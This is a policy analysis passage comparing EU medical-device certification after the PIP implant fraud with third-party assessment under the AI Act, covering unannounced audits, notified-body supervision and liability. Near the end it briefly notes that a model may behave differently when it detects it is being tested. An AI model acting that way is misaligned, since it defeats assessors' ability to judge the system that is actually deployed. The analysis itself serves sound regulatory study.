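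Before a member state designates a notified body, experts from the Commission and other member states assess the body alongside the national authority. Under the earlier directives, notified bodies varied greatly in how closely they examined clinical evidence and how readily they used unannounced inspections. The joint assessment gives other countries a say before a weak notified body can approve products for the whole EU market.

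After designation, national authorities again do most of the supervision. The home authority must reassess each notified body every year, including on site, and reviews staff files and samples of its technical assessments. According to the European Commission, there is no direct central oversight and coordination remains insufficient. National authorities apply the requirements differently, so notified bodies do too. If PIP were operating today, a German authority would still supervise TÜV's audits of the French factory.

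### What the rules have achieved and cost

There is little evidence on how unannounced audits have worked. It is hard to find figures on how many of these audits certifiers have carried out, or how often they found a fault that an announced visit had missed. The Commission's evaluation mentions them mainly as a complaint, listing "resource-intensive unannounced audits" among what manufacturers and others find unpredictable.

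The Commission reports that no major safety crisis has occurred under the new rules. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because the regulation had applied for only four and a half years when the Commission wrote, while PIP's fraud went undiscovered for more than seven. Most devices on the market also still had certificates issued under the old directives.

There is better evidence that national authorities are active. They now check more than eight times as many product samples as before, but they carry out the same number of factory inspections, and fewer than a quarter of the inspections they recorded had a matching final report.

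Designating notified bodies under the regulation has been slow. Few had been designated when it took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The process has taken 1,041 days on average, though the most recent applicant needed 745. The longest delays arose while notified bodies and national authorities dealt with corrective plans, not during the joint team's work. By October 2025 there were 51 designated bodies, and their capacity for most devices was again close to its level under the directives.

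A new certificate usually takes 6 to 18 months if it covers only the quality system, and 13 to 24 months if it also covers a product. Manufacturers and notified bodies each account for about half of that time. In one survey, more than half of the notified bodies said that over 75% of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate.

The money figures come from small surveys, but they suggest that certifiers' fees are a minor part of the bill.

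| Average cost of a common type of quality system certificate | First certificate | Latest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's total cost | €641,878 | €882,988 |
| Notified body's fee | €43,417 | €48,968 |

The totals include staff, documentation and clinical data. Only 25 manufacturers reported a total for their first certificate and 56 for their latest, so part of the apparent rise may come from comparing different companies. Keeping a certificate cost €73,244 a year, and notified bodies' fees made up roughly a third of that. The yearly sum covers both surveillance and renewal, so the audits that PIP prompted can account for only a modest share of manufacturers' spending.

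Some manufacturers responded by dropping products. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, a trade association, more than half of manufacturers planned to reduce their range. In 2024 only 52% intended to move their orphan devices, which serve small groups of patients, to the new rules. Almost 60% of health professionals reported shortages over three years. The Commission could not work out how much of this the regulation had caused, because nobody knows how many devices are on the market and companies also withdraw products that are old or sell poorly.

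The backlog forced the EU to postpone its deadlines. Under certain conditions, Regulation 2023/607 lets high-risk devices with old certificates stay on sale until the end of 2027, and lower-risk ones until the end of 2028. By October 2024, notified bodies had issued 10,554 certificates for medical devices under the new rules, compared with 25,034 under the directives. The first figure is about 42% of the second, though the Commission calls them comparable.

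### The proposal to simplify the rules

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed amending the regulation as part of a wider package on health and competitiveness (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, 2026). It estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered one unnecessary for targeted changes.

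Certificates would no longer expire after a maximum of five years. The notified body would review a device periodically instead of recertifying it, with the depth of review depending on the risk. PIP's history suggests that little would be lost, since TÜV repeatedly renewed its certification without discovering the fraud.

The proposal would reduce the role of notified bodies in assessing low- to medium-risk and medium- to high-risk devices, the two classes below Class III. It would also strengthen the regular monitoring of notified bodies, now mainly a national task, by involving experts from the Commission and other member states.

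The change to unannounced audits is more contentious. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists that certifiers should be able to make such audits without a specific reason, not only "for cause" (*Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations*, 2026). Notified bodies warned Parliament and the member states in an open letter that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced production checks. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband's July 2026 press release about the letter, managing director Joachim Bühler said that many defects would come to light only after someone became suspicious or patients had been harmed.

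TÜV-Verband represents companies that earn money from these audits, and it also complains in its press release that the reform endangers their finances. Its position is awkward for TÜV Rheinland, which told the French courts that an unannounced visit serves to follow up a particular suspicion. The PIP case still strongly supports the objection, because routine unannounced visits are useful against a fraud that nobody suspects. If auditors may arrive unannounced only when they have cause, the law returns to something close to the duty to be alert, and TÜV Rheinland's defence was that it had no cause.

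A system based on suspicion also needs good information. Eudamed, the EU's device database, is meant to hold incident reports, but its incident module was still unfinished when the Commission made its proposal. In summer 2026 a trade group for notified bodies asked for access to the database so that its members could carry out the risk-based oversight the Commission wants (RAPS's *Euro Roundup*). Without access, notified bodies would depend largely on what manufacturers choose to tell them, as TÜV did.

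The proposal has met little resistance from the EU institutions. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026) welcomed it in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. Parliament's health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text, notified bodies must still carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years.

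## What the case implies for third-party assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes the CE marking and notified bodies, which are outside assessors, from product law, but it lets most high-risk AI systems go on sale in the EU without an outside assessor examining them. It also requires less of a notified body after it has issued a certificate than the Device Regulation does. The PIP case gives reasons to worry about this, though some of its lessons don't apply well to software.

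### Who assesses what

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, law enforcement and biometrics. The second is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU law already requires a third-party assessment. This second group includes many medical devices that use AI.

| AI system | Who assesses it |
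|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider does not fully apply them | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires |
| General-purpose models | No notified body |

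Under what the Act calls internal control, a provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues point out that the provider does this once, with no later surveillance (*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, 2026). They work for Germany's accreditation body, the public authority that checks whether assessors are competent.

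The biometric systems in question identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. Their providers can choose any notified body, but if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the notified body's job, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Once standards are in place, a biometrics provider that applies them in full can do without a notified body, but the standards are late. The law firm CMS dates the draft standard on quality systems to 30 October 2025, and the German engineering association VDE describes the standard on assessment itself as forthcoming.

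*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the rules for products in July 2026. The law on each product still determines whether a notified body takes part, and adding AI to a product does not by itself require one. The amendment also moved machinery out of this system, and the Commission will instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules.

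Jacobs and colleagues found that the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not cover AI in most custom-made medical devices. The Act counts AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment, and most custom-made devices do not need one, even in the higher risk classes.

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may do this when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. Under the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, providers of the most capable models should also choose independent external evaluators to test them, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the provider looks for qualified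 evaluators and finds none.

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products. The July 2026 amendment postponed them because standards and national arrangements for assessment were behind schedule. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

### The argument from PIP

The case against relying on notified bodies has four premises: assessors tend to be lenient with companies that pay them, audits of procedures and documents do not show what a company actually supplies, companies can prepare for inspections they know are coming, and assessors themselves need supervision. If all four are true, assessments under the AI Act will fail to detect a company determined to deceive, unless the law guards against each weakness.

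The Device Regulation contains safeguards on all four points. The AI Act leaves out most of them.

| | Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | At least every 12 months | "Periodic", with no set interval |
| Unannounced audits | Required at least every five years | Not mentioned |
| Product tests after certification | Required during unannounced audits | Allowed |
| Rotation of auditors | Required | Not mentioned |
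| Pay that depends on results | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Vetting of new notified bodies | National authority, Commission and other member states | National authority |

The right-hand column describes the Act's own procedure for notified bodies, set out in Annex VII, and its general rules on those bodies. AI in a medical device still goes through the Device Regulation's audits, including the unannounced ones. A face recognition system can therefore get less scrutiny after certification than software that analyses X-rays.

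This application of PIP to the AI Act is an inference from comparing the two laws. Jacobs and colleagues reach some of the same conclusions by reasoning instead from the way AI systems change and the difficulty of seeing how they work.

### Assessors paid by their clients

French judges found that auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary, which had grown close to PIP, played down the faults they discovered. That is evidence about one firm and one client, but writers on AI auditing make a more general argument from incentives. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) warns that auditors under contract to a developer risk "audit washing" by catering to their client's interests. It calls these second-party audits and reserves "third-party" for auditors with no contract with the developer. By that definition, a notified body chosen and paid by the provider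 is hardly a third party.

According to the European Commission's *Article 31* page, the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and its competitors, to avoid consultancy that could compromise its judgement, and to have procedures that safeguard impartiality. These rules keep a firm from certifying a system it helped build, but they do much less to prevent bias in an auditor who has visited the same client for ten years and does not want to lose it.

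The July 2026 amendment goes further for some systems. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is usually responsible for any required third-party assessment. The same applies to systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. AI in products is excluded if it would qualify only because it uses the company's own model. The Commission must entrust the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. It can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but a body that depends on the Commission for the work has less reason to please the provider. This is therefore probably the Act's best answer to the conflict of interest in the PIP case.

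However, for most listed uses the Act has providers assess their own systems instead of using a paid assessor, and a provider has an even stronger interest in passing. The justification for self-assessment in EU product law is that the manufacturer knows its product best. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, contrasted this with medicines, which a public authority assesses before they go on sale. PIP knew its gel better than anyone, but that knowledge did not protect patients. The case is therefore a better argument for changing who picks the assessor than for doing without one.

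### Checking the product as well as the paperwork

TÜV certified a dossier in which PIP described the approved gel. The AI Act lets notified bodies examine more than a dossier. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs this for its task. It can demand further tests and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have failed. Hartmann and colleagues consider it insufficient for outside auditors only to query a system and observe its outputs, so access to the model may matter a good deal.

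These powers are strongest before certification. Afterwards, the notified body "may" carry out additional tests during its audits. Jacobs and colleagues describe the surveillance as including such tests, but a notified body could comply with the annex without ever running one. A good first examination cannot catch a change like PIP's substitution, most of which happened after TÜV had approved the quality system.

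Documents still matter, as PIP's purchase records showed. Jacobs and colleagues say that testing an AI system without examining the organisation behind it is also inconclusive, since the system may change as it learns and its behaviour may be hard to predict. They want notified bodies to assess both the system and the organisation. Under the original Act, some products could pass assessment with no audit of the quality system, and the Commission's proposed amendment would have allowed others to pass with no test of the AI. The final amendment requires an assessment of the quality system, keeps the provisions on testing, and extends Annex VII's periodic audits to AI in products.

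### Whether AI has a materials check

French investigators exposed the scale of PIP's fraud by comparing the gel it bought with the implants it made. An auditor could try something similar with computing power, though the Act contains no such procedure.

Suppose a provider declares that it trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment, or 6 × 10²² in total. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 42,000 hours to do this. If the provider's computing bills show only 5,000 chip-hours, it cannot have trained the model as declared, and may have adapted someone else's. If they show 100,000 chip-hours, it may have used data it did not declare, but failed runs and experiments could also explain the difference.

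The check would therefore work best for detecting a shortfall, as it did with PIP. It would reveal little about small systems, which need little computing power, or about systems built on a model the provider bought from another company. A provider could also falsify its bills, but the auditor could check them with the cloud company, much as TÜV could have checked with NuSil.

Software also allows a more exact check than implants do. An auditor could compute a digital fingerprint of the certified model file and compare it with that of the file in use. The fingerprints would differ after any substitution, but also after any legitimate update, so the provider would need to log and explain each update.

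### Surprise visits

PIP's staff hid the industrial gel when they knew auditors were coming. Annex VII of the AI Act gives the notified body access to the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but it does not mention unannounced visits. A notified body could write them into its contracts. But providers can choose their notified body, so one that insisted on unannounced visits might lose business.

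A surprise visit to an AI developer's office would reveal less than one to a factory, since staff can replace a model remotely in minutes. The closest equivalent for AI is probably for the assessor to use the product as an ordinary customer would, without telling the provider. Annex VII of the AI Act allows such tests but does not require them. They resemble the checks under the Device Regulation in which notified bodies may take samples from the market.

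Public authorities have stronger powers. EU market surveillance law lets them make unannounced inspections, and the July 2026 amendment gives the AI Office the same power over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, even before opening a formal investigation. But authorities supervise the whole market and have no duty to visit each certified provider, so they are likely to inspect where they already suspect a problem, and for years nobody suspected PIP's gel.

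### Supervising the assessors

Germany's authority oversaw TÜV's audits in France, and the AI Act keeps this system of national supervision. Each member state must have an authority that designates and monitors notified bodies, and an organisation that wants to become one applies to the authority in its own country. That authority can leave the job of assessing applicants to the national accreditation body, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 28 Notifying Authorities*.

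The Act's general procedure has no equivalent of the Device Regulation's joint assessment. The Commission and the other member states can object only after the national authority has announced its decision. They have two weeks if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it does not, which is enough time to read a file but hardly enough to test an assessor's competence. The European Commission's *Article 37* page describes a further power to intervene later. If there is reason to doubt a notified body, the Commission investigates, and it can withdraw the designation itself if the member state fails to act. Like TÜV's duty to be alert, this power depends on somebody first noticing a problem.

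Accreditation is a serious check, and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the requirements for assessors are generally well suited to AI. They work for the body that accredits assessors in Germany, so they are well informed but not neutral.

The transitional rules look weaker. Notified bodies that already assess products may assess the AI in them before they are designated under the AI Act, and have until 28 January 2028 to apply. In the meantime, they need evidence from their existing designation that they are independent and have staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI. But few authorities probably checked for AI expertise when they designated a firm to assess lifts or toys.

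Even with better supervision of assessors, the public would still depend on them. In PIP's case, the warnings came from surgeons and from a tip-off. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no access to data and models, while the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from large platforms. The PIP case supports their point, which may apply even more strongly to AI because a surgeon can see that an implant has ruptured, whereas a job applicant can't tell from a rejection that the system was biased.

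### Where the comparison breaks down

PIP committed deliberate fraud over a fixed recipe. A laboratory could test whether an implant contained NuSil gel, and the result would hold for as long as the implant existed. With AI, the more common problem may be an honest provider whose system gets worse. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes more biased over time because its outputs influence the data it learns from. Continuous monitoring would help with that much more than a surprise visit would.

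Annex VII requires the provider to tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. PIP had a similar duty before changing a raw material, but ignored it. Such a rule works with honest companies, which may well be the majority.

Assessors also lack settled tests for much of what the Act requires. Competent auditors could disagree about whether a system is accurate enough or whether its training data represent the right people, whereas competent laboratories would agree on the chemistry of a gel. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The PIP case is therefore most relevant to checking whether the AI system in use is the one the notified body approved, and much less relevant to judging whether the approved system was any good.

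### The risk of too few assessors

The delays under the Device Regulation are a warning against strict rules. The AI Act has already had its own postponement, before any of its high-risk duties took effect. The July 2026 amendment is meant to avoid a shortage of notified bodies. It lets existing bodies start early and allows a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this.

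The delays with devices are a strong argument against suddenly requiring notified bodies for every listed use. Recruitment, education and credit scoring would bring in many systems, and few assessors have experience with them. The delays are a weaker argument against stricter audits under Annex VII. Only biometric systems can use that procedure among the listed uses, so an unannounced test every few years would add little work. The delays also arose largely from designating notified bodies and from incomplete applications, not from surprise visits. Joint assessment is harder to defend because it would add a step to designation, which has already proved slow.

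### Who pays if an assessor is negligent

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, would not have helped PIP's victims sue TÜV, because notified bodies are not among the parties it makes liable. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving fault, and in some cases from others such as importers and distributors. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may choose to compensate victims through a public scheme.

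A certificate does not protect the provider from liability. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a product with a CE marking can still fail to meet mandatory safety requirements, and that its maker remains liable. But the directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, not discrimination alone, so someone who loses a job offer to a biased system would need another legal basis for a claim.

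The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The proposal mainly targeted providers and users of AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so claims against a negligent certifier depend on national law, as they did for PIP's victims.

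The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but, like the old Devices Directive, does not specify who can sue them. Courts have not had to decide this because the high-risk duties do not yet apply, but the PIP rulings suggest how they might. The Act requires notified bodies to suspend or withdraw certificates from systems that no longer comply, subject to proportionality. In the PIP case, the EU court derived the duty to be alert from a similar rule, so notified bodies probably have the same duty under the AI Act.

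It is less certain that a person harmed by a certified AI system could claim against the notified body in Germany. The Bundesgerichtshof allowed claims over breast implants partly because certification takes the place of approval by a public authority. That reasoning fits a biometric system that needs a notified body, but it fits less well if the provider could have applied the standards and certified the system itself, because the law then treats outside assessment as optional.

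If the duty to be alert does apply, the awkward result of the PIP litigation could recur. Annex VII does not require surprise visits or tests after certification, so a notified body that carried out only its periodic audits would have little evidence of a problem and therefore little liability. Systems assessed under internal control have no certifier to sue.
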